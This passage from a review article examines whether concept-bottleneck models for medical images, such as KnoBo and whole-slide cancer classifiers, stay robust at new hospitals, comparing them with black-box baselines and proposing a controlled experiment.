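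The team then replaced the concept scores on the original test images with zeros, shuffled them between patients, or substituted the radiologists' ratings. None of these changes altered any diagnosis. The concepts had helped somewhat during training, but the finished model relied almost entirely on the other path, so the drop of 0.157 is better evidence about an ordinary network than about a bottleneck. Ali and colleagues also cite an earlier lung model that learned radiological findings alongside the diagnosis. Its AUC was about 0.992 on LIDC-IDRI and 0.923 at an independent institution.

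### Removing the unnamed part of a classifier

A study of cancer slides allows a much cleaner comparison, because it tests the same classifier with and without the information its concepts can't express. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, cut each slide into thousands of small tiles and used a vision-language model for pathology to turn every tile into a list of features. A classifier computes a weighted average of these lists, z, and makes its diagnosis from z with a linear layer. The software then rewrites z as a sum of about 25 terms from a list of 989, such as "necrosis":

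z = a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + r,

where t₁ is the direction that stands for the first term, a₁ is how strongly the slide shows it, and r is the remainder that the chosen terms can't express. Because the last layer is linear, the diagnosis splits up in the same way, into a contribution from each term and one from r. Dropping the contribution from r turns the classifier into a concept bottleneck.

The team trained its models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and tested them without retraining on slides from another research collection, CPTAC. Three tasks were available in both: telling two types of lung cancer apart, recognising an aggressive subtype of breast cancer called basal-like, and recognising colorectal cancers with a particular fault in DNA repair. The table also includes a separate model that finds the terms in every tile instead of in the average, and diagnoses from those. Each cell gives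 the AUC on TCGA, then on CPTAC.

| Task | CPTAC slides | Full classifier | Concepts only | Concepts found tile by tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 1,343 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.97 |
| Breast | 261 | 0.92, 0.84 | 0.86, 0.75 | 0.91, 0.86 |
| Colorectal | 73 | 0.97, 0.80 | 0.94, 0.68 | 0.72, 0.70 |

Dropping the remainder r made the classifier less robust. The AUC fell by 0.11 instead of 0.08 on breast cancer and by 0.26 instead of 0.17 on colorectal cancer. Dropping r should have helped if it mostly held false cues specific to TCGA, so it seems to have contained real signs of disease that carried over. The colorectal result rests on only 73 slides, but the direction was the same in both tasks. On lung cancer there was almost no loss.

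The tile-by-tile model's results are more favorable to concepts. On breast cancer it lost 0.05, less than the full classifier, and had the highest AUC of the three on CPTAC. Its small loss on colorectal cancer means little, since its AUC on TCGA varied greatly between training runs. Unlike the full classifier, it also had help from a second foundation model, Virchow2, which guided its attention to particular tiles.

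Within TCGA, the tile-by-tile model averaged an AUC of 0.90 over seven tasks and the concepts-only classifier 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a black-box classifier built on Virchow2. The external test didn't include the black-box classifier, so it is unknown whether it would have kept its lead on CPTAC.

### Whether a concept keeps its meaning

These AUCs don't measure whether "necrosis" still refers to necrosis on the new slides. Lazard and colleagues tested this indirectly. One language model wrote a short description of each cancer type from the terms that contributed most to the diagnosis, and another compared it with a description that a pathologist had condensed from the medical literature. The F1 score for this comparison penalizes both false statements and omissions. From TCGA to CPTAC, the score stayed at 0.52 for one lung cancer and rose from 0.49 to 0.58 for the other. It fell from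 0.52 to 0.31 for breast cancer and from 0.43 to 0.27 for colorectal cancer.

The concepts and the diagnosis held up or weakened together, as the sceptics would predict, though this pattern comes from only three tasks. The smaller collections may also lack some of the features in the textbook description, and a score for a whole group of slides can't show how often the model finds a term in the wrong patient.

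In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the meaning of concepts more directly, using data from patients who had abdominal CT scans. They started with foundation models that turn a scan, a radiologist's report or a set of laboratory results into a list of features. They then used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list using only a few of its thousands of units, hoping that each unit would stand for one recognisable thing. For a given unit, a language model compared 20 Stanford patients in whom it was strongly active with 20 in whom it wasn't, and described the difference in words, such as "metastatic disease".

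To check a description, the language model received 40 other patients in random order and picked out the 20 in whom it expected the unit to be active. The team counted the unit as interpretable if the model sorted at least 75 per cent of the patients correctly, which guessing would achieve about once in 500 attempts. Among the units that took radiologists' reports as input, 88.6 per cent passed at Stanford. At other sites, 76.6 per cent of the descriptions passed at a community hospital and 86.7 per cent at the Mayo Clinic.

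Most of these concepts clearly kept their meaning. But they came from text in which a radiologist had already described the findings, so a new scanner couldn't affect them the way it affects an image classifier. The units that took scans as input were harder to name, and only 52.5 per cent of them passed. The 75 per cent threshold is also lenient for medical use, since a concept can pass while being wrong about one patient in four. With 40 patients per test, units close to the threshold could pass at one hospital and fail at another by chance.

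Some evidence suggests that image concepts also carried over. At Stanford, three units that respond to calcified or hardened arteries predicted many kinds of heart and vascular disease in the following years. Holland and colleagues reproduced 98.7 per cent of these associations at the community hospital and 93.4 per cent at the Mayo Clinic. An association counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the same direction, even if it was much weaker. The results therefore show that the units still responded to something medically relevant, but not that they were as accurate as before. Calcium is also among the easiest things to see on a CT scan, and CT was the type of scan least affected by a change of machine in earlier research.

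### The measured losses side by side

The table lists the losses from these tests and from Gao and colleagues' skin study. AUC losses are on a scale from 0 to 1 and F1 losses are in percentage points, so the two can't be compared. Cells are empty where there is no comparable measurement. For the cancer slides, the black-box column refers to the full classifier, and the concept column refers to the agreement between the written descriptions and the medical literature.

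| Study | Shift | Concept loss | Diagnosis loss | Black-box loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffett and colleagues | Mammograms, Duke to Emory | 0.32 AUC | 0.10 AUC | 0.27 AUC on margins, 0.08 on malignancy |
| Moffett and colleagues | Mammograms, Duke to iCAD | 0.25 AUC | | 0.23 AUC on margins |
| Pang and colleagues, with guidance | Blood cells, PBC to Scirep and RaabinWBC | | About 29 and 41 F1 points | |
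| Pang and colleagues, with guidance | Skin photographs, two collections | | 17 F1 points | |
| Gao and colleagues | Skin photographs, same two collections | | 12.5 F1 points | |
| *Training-free Test-time Improvement*, VGG16, eight images per type | Blood cells, PBC to RaabinWBC | | 49 F1 points before repair, 45 after | |
| Ali and colleagues | Lung CT, LIDC-IDRI to LNDb | | 0.157 AUC | |
| Lazard and colleagues, concepts only | Lung cancer slides, TCGA to CPTAC | None | 0.01 AUC | None |
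| Lazard and colleagues, concepts only | Breast cancer slides, TCGA to CPTAC | 0.21 F1 (scale 0 to 1) | 0.11 AUC | 0.08 AUC |
| Lazard and colleagues, concepts only | Colorectal cancer slides, TCGA to CPTAC | 0.16 F1 (scale 0 to 1) | 0.26 AUC | 0.17 AUC |
| Holland and colleagues | Radiology reports, Stanford to two outside hospitals | 12 and 2 points fewer concepts keep their meaning | | |

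## Does the gain come from the bottleneck, the medical text or the test design?

Concept-based models showed no clear advantage in the few tests at real new sites that included a comparable black-box network. But when Yang and colleagues reversed a confounder, KnoBo beat a fine-tuned transformer by 41.8 percentage points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin lesions. That lead could come from the bottleneck, from the medical text KnoBo learned from, or from a test that is unusually hard for any model relying on the confounder. The team's own comparisons partly separate these explanations.

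### Medical text without a bottleneck

All the models in the comparison learned from the same medical images during pretraining, and the transformer also learned from the accompanying text, so general exposure to radiology reports can't explain KnoBo's lead. KnoBo also learned from a language model's yes-or-no answers about each of its 150 findings.

To measure what those answers contribute by themselves, the team used a baseline called language-shaped learning (LSL). They trained the pretrained transformer further on the same images, findings and yes-or-no answers, with the loss

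y × max(0, 0.6 − s) + (1 − y) × s,

where s is the similarity between the image's features and the text of the finding, and y is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. This pulls s up to at least 0.6 for findings that are present and pushes it down for the rest. The team then fitted a linear layer to all the transformer's features, which have no names. LSL therefore has KnoBo's finding labels but no bottleneck.

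On the reversed X-rays, LSL was 55.1 per cent accurate, compared with 58.8 per cent for KnoBo and 17.0 per cent for the fine-tuned transformer. LSL achieved 38.1 points of KnoBo's 41.8-point gain over the transformer, which leaves 9 per cent of the gain to attribute to the bottleneck. On skin lesions, LSL was 59.1 per cent accurate, compared with 70.5 per cent for KnoBo and 47.6 per cent for the transformer, which leaves 50 per cent of the gain to attribute to the bottleneck.

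These shares depend on the baseline and the measure. The table also includes a linear probe. Like KnoBo's detectors, the probe freezes the pretrained transformer and fits only a linear layer to its features. All gains are in percentage points.

| Baseline and measure | KnoBo's gain, X-rays | Left after LSL | KnoBo's gain, skin | Left after LSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer, reversed images | 41.8 | 3.7 (9%) | 22.9 | 11.4 (50%) |
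| Linear probe, reversed images | 28.1 | 3.7 (13%) | 18.4 | 11.4 (62%) |
| Fine-tuned transformer, mean of in-domain and reversed | 17.5 | 3.3 (19%) | 6.7 | 4.3 (64%) |

The split is only a rough guide, because LSL differs from KnoBo in more than the bottleneck. LSL retrained the whole transformer, while KnoBo left it frozen, and only KnoBo penalized weights with the wrong sign.

The results also differ widely between tests, which the averages don't show. On X-rays, LSL beat KnoBo by 53.8 to 38.8 per cent when age was the confounder, but KnoBo won by 52.3 to 31.8 when the confounder was the hospital source. Over the four X-ray tests that don't involve the hospital, LSL averaged 60.9 per cent and KnoBo 60.4, so the bottleneck gave no gain on those tests.

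The skin results show the same pattern. KnoBo led by 77.5 to 27.9 per cent on the hospital test, but only by 70.5 to 66.9 on average over the other four. The paper gives 70.5 as KnoBo's average over all five skin tests, apparently leaving out the hospital test. The correct figure is 71.9, which raises the bottleneck's share in the first row from 50 to 53 per cent. The case for the bottleneck thus depends mainly on two tests, though a change of hospital is the shift that matters most in this debate.

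### A bottleneck without trained detectors

Two other baselines have a bottleneck but no detectors trained on answers from reports. They score each finding by the similarity between its text and the image. LaBo gets candidate findings from GPT-4 and selects a separate list for each dataset, using that dataset's training images. The post-hoc hybrid uses KnoBo's findings and adds a path from the image features to the diagnosis that bypasses them.

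Neither the hybrid nor LaBo did much better than the linear probe. On reversed X-rays, the hybrid scored 30.6 per cent, the linear probe 30.7 and LaBo 34.8. On skin lesions, all three scored between 51.4 and 52.1 per cent. A list of sensible findings is therefore not enough, even in a bottleneck. The hybrid's side path gives it the same features as the linear probe, which probably explains why their scores are so close. LaBo has no side path, but Yang and colleagues point out that it chooses its findings from confounded images.

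The team also removed parts of KnoBo one at a time. One version replaced the trained detectors with similarity scores, and another dropped the penalty that pushes each weight towards the sign a language model had chosen. The table shows accuracy on X-rays in per cent.

| Model | Trained on finding labels | Bottleneck | Preferred signs | In-domain | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | No | No | No | 95.2 | 30.7 |
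| LaBo | No | Yes | No | 93.5 | 34.8 |
| LSL | Yes | No | No | 86.9 | 55.1 |
| KnoBo without preferred signs | Yes | Yes | No | 91.6 | 48.1 |
| KnoBo without trained detectors | No | Yes | Yes | 87.8 | 51.5 |
| KnoBo | Yes | Yes | Yes | 89.7 | 58.8 |

Without the preferred signs, KnoBo did 7 points worse than LSL on the reversed images, although both had learned from the same finding labels. Restoring the signs raised its accuracy by 10.7 points. The penalty on each weight is tiny, but it applies to all 300. On X-rays, the bottleneck seems to help mainly by giving each weight a name, so that a language model can choose its sign. Nobody could choose signs this way for the unnamed features in LSL. The preferred signs are medical knowledge that only a bottleneck can use, so no calculation can cleanly divide the gain between the bottleneck and the medical knowledge.

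On skin lesions, each removal lowered the reported average by less than 1.5 points. These averages are weak evidence because they are inconsistent with the gaps reported beside them and probably exclude the hospital test.

The medical articles added very little to accuracy. When GPT-4 listed X-ray findings without reading any documents, KnoBo's mean of in-domain and reversed accuracy was 72.9 per cent, compared with 74.3 with PubMed articles and 72.0 with textbooks. On skin lesions, the list made without documents scored 78.4 per cent and the PubMed list 78.3. The useful text was mostly in the reports, though using 100 of them per X-ray finding for the detectors, instead of 2,000, lowered the mean only from 74.3 to 72.5 per cent.

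Yan and colleagues provide independent evidence that recognising the findings well matters more than listing them. They kept the same GPT-4 findings but replaced BioViL, their medical vision-language model, with two others. On the reversed age test, accuracy fell from 50.7 per cent to 20.1 with MedCLIP and 15.0 with the general-purpose CLIP. Both accuracies were still 11 to 15 points higher than those of classifiers fitted to the same models' image features, so the concept scores helped, but how much they helped depended heavily on the model that produced them.

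They also tried irrelevant findings, which they got by asking GPT-4 for random visual features of a photograph. With these, the model was 56.0 per cent accurate at telling six diagnoses apart on ordinary NIH X-rays, compared with 63.3 per cent with the real findings and about 17 per cent for guessing. Most of the accuracy on ordinary images therefore didn't depend on the findings being relevant, which suggests leakage. The team didn't try irrelevant findings on the reversed tests, where they could have learned much more about what caused the gain.

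### What a complete reversal can show

In KnoBo's confounded training sets, the confounder and the diagnosis are perfectly correlated. If all the effusions come from one hospital and all the atelectasis from another, the images and diagnoses alone don't show whether a network should learn to distinguish the diseases or the hospitals. The test therefore measures how much outside knowledge helps when the training data can't separate the disease from the confounder. That can happen in practice, as it did with the early COVID-19 datasets, but with most confounders, some images don't fit the pattern.

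The concept model's lead didn't require total confounding in training. The nearest test of partial confounding is the age mixture that Yan and colleagues built. When 10 per cent of the training images (about 400 of 4,000) were exceptions to the age pattern, the concept model scored 53.4 per cent and BioViL's image features scored 13.7 per cent. That lead of 39.7 points compares with 41.3 points without exceptions. Another bottleneck, which learns its own mapping from images to concepts, improved from 32.9 to 35.8 per cent with the exceptions.

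However, the test set was still completely reversed. Suppose the classifier on image features is right about every patient who fits the training pattern. At a hospital where age is unrelated to the diagnosis, half the patients fit, and the classifier's accuracy is about 57 per cent. The concept model does better there if it is right about more than 60 per cent of the patients who fit. At a hospital with the same 90/10 mix as the training set, the classifier's accuracy is 91 per cent, and the concept model would have to be right about nearly 96 per cent of the patients who fit to match it. A concept model that is much better at the first hospital could therefore be worse at the second.

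Developers of ordinary networks can also use the exceptions. Weighting each exception nine times as heavily as any other image would stop age from predicting the diagnosis in the 90/10 mixture, but neither team tried this. Yan and colleagues did test Fish and LISA, two algorithms that use the recorded age groups, but these reached only 17.0 and 14.2 per cent on the mixture.

The way researchers choose the final version of a model can add to the gap. Yang and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest validation accuracy, but their validation images contained the same false pattern as the training images. This rule favours versions that rely heavily on that pattern, and it may have hurt the fine-tuned transformer most, because training could change all of its weights. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) notes that inconsistent datasets, network designs and selection rules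 can hide whether a method for handling domain shift helps.

A real move to a new hospital can also cause failures that reversing a confounder such as sex or age doesn't reproduce, because the confounder can be reversed without changing image quality. *KneeFS-Net* (2026) describes a model for grading knee arthritis that was tested on X-rays from two new sources without retraining. Its agreement with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.803 for 271 knees from a Bangladeshi hospital and 0.656 for 1,000 knees from a teleradiology network. Both sources had a different mix of grades from the training data, but the hospital's images had similar noise to the training images, while the network's varied much more.

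The reversed tests also have equal numbers of images in each class, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to false alarms where a disease is rare. Suppose a classifier has 80 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity. On a balanced test set, 80 per cent of the patients it flags have the disease, but at a prevalence of 5 per cent only about 17 per cent do. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested networks across public X-ray collections and found that F1 fell much more sharply than AUC. The networks typically kept their sensitivity but lost specificity.

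KnoBo's X-ray detectors did face one real change of site, since they were trained on images from Boston and then used to score images from NIH and Stanford. Those scores were useful enough to fit a new label head. But Yang and colleagues fitted that label head to images from the new sites and didn't report how accurately the detectors recognised the findings there, so the experiment doesn't show how a finished model would perform at a new site without refitting.

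### The price on ordinary images

KnoBo's robustness comes with little loss of accuracy on ordinary X-rays but a good deal on ordinary skin images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five collections of each kind, with no planted confounder and with training and test images from the same source.

| Model | X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer | 70.2 | 84.3 |
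| Linear probe | 73.8 | 82.8 |
| LSL | 67.0 | 77.2 |
| Post-hoc hybrid | 74.7 | 81.7 |
| LaBo | 72.1 | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 73.1 | 78.1 |

On X-rays, KnoBo was only 0.7 points less accurate than the linear probe on average, but the difference varied between collections. On the COVID-19 collection, KnoBo scored 88.0 per cent, the linear probe 94.9 and the fine-tuned transformer 96.5. KnoBo was 6.1 points more accurate than LSL on ordinary X-rays, but only 3.7 points more accurate on the reversed ones. LSL retrained the whole transformer on the findings, which may have destroyed other useful features, while KnoBo kept the transformer frozen.

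On skin lesions, KnoBo had an error rate of 21.9 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent for the fine-tuned transformer. This gap of 6.2 points widens to 7.8 when one of the five collections, which has only 20 test images, is excluded.

The paper ranks the models by an overall score that gives equal weight to the confounded and ordinary tests. KnoBo scores 73.7 per cent on X-rays, clearly ahead of the runner-up, LSL, at 69.0. On skin lesions it scores 78.2 per cent, only slightly ahead of the transformer at 77.9. The equal weighting is not an estimate of how often a hospital will meet a reversed confounder.

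### Few datasets with reliable concept labels

Concept labels from experts would show whether a detector recognises its findings, but they are scarce. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reviewed the datasets in 123 papers on concept-based models published since 2020. The bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used appeared in 72 of them, while no medical dataset appeared in more than 15. Seven of the ten most popular datasets had noisy or missing concept labels, including three of the five medical ones. For example, many findings in CheXpert, the Stanford X-ray collection, have no label because the radiologist's report doesn't mention them.

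With labels like these, researchers often can't tell whether a poor result comes from the model or the data. The team therefore built artificial datasets in which they know every concept and the rule connecting them to the label. In one, a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two types, based on body parts such as the mouth and feet. The training pictures show six kinds of foot and the test pictures show ten, which is a small domain shift.

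An ordinary network was 88 per cent accurate on the robots. A bottleneck with the correct concepts reached 92.0 per cent after the team replaced its uncertain concept scores with the true values. A bottleneck whose concepts covered only the six familiar feet reached 85.7 per cent. Even with every concept corrected, it correctly classified only 77 per cent of the robots with unfamiliar feet, because none of its concepts could describe those feet. An unfamiliar form of a disease at a new hospital could cause the same problem.

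In another test, they replaced a model's concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers, which removed the finer detail in the scores without changing any answer. For bottlenecks with automatically generated concepts, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 5 to 11 points, so these models had relied on leakage. The test is relevant to KnoBo, whose 150 findings also come from a language model, and researchers could run it there because it needs no concept labels.

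The robot experiment also shows why KnoBo's gain from its preferred weight signs doesn't prove that those signs are medically right. Skirzyński and colleagues prevented a bottleneck from giving the concept "has knees" a negative weight, although the true weight was negative. Accuracy rose because the detector identified knees no better than chance, and the model now ignored its output. But correcting all the uncertain concepts then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model.

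A bottleneck can still have a large advantage when the label follows a strict checklist. The task in a second dataset is to check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The model can pass uncertain boards to a person, but must be 99 per cent accurate on the rest. The bottleneck classified 79.8 per cent of the boards itself, and an ordinary network only 2.6 per cent. When the images were too coarse to read easily, the bottleneck's share fell to 58.8 per cent, since one wrongly predicted concept can make a valid board look invalid.

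These artificial tasks are much simpler than medical diagnosis, but one result also held on real skin images. On Derm7pt, which has seven findings labelled by clinicians, correcting all the uncertain findings raised a bottleneck model's accuracy from 69.0 to 83.8 per cent. With automatically generated labels, accuracy fell from 69.7 to 68.8 per cent.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

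A decisive experiment would start every model from the same frozen transformer and change one thing at a time:

1. Researchers would train models with and without finding labels, and with and without a bottleneck. For the models without a bottleneck, a small added layer could learn from the finding labels, so that nobody has to retrain the transformer.
2. They would give the bottleneck the preferred signs, no signs or randomly shuffled signs, and either real findings or the same number of irrelevant ones.
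3. They would train each version on data in which 100, 99, 90, 70 or 50 per cent of the images fit the false pattern. They would include an ordinary network trained with reweighting, choose all settings by the same rule and repeat each run several times.
4. They would report accuracy separately for patients who fit the pattern and patients who don't, which allows anyone to calculate the result for a different mix.
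5. They would then test the finished models at a hospital that supplied no training data, with the same radiologists labelling the findings there and at the training site.

If the finding labels produce the gain, models that have them will do better with or without a bottleneck. If the named findings matter, the bottleneck will do worse with shuffled signs or irrelevant findings. If the gain depends on the test design, it will shrink as exceptions become more common and may vanish at the new hospital.

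The cartoon robots offer an easy way to try the first four steps. In the published experiments, the robots' colours are unrelated to their type, but researchers could make colour match type in training and reverse the match in the test. The fifth step needs several thousand images from real patients, because a difference as small as the 3.7 points between KnoBo and LSL on X-rays could easily be due to chance in a smaller test.
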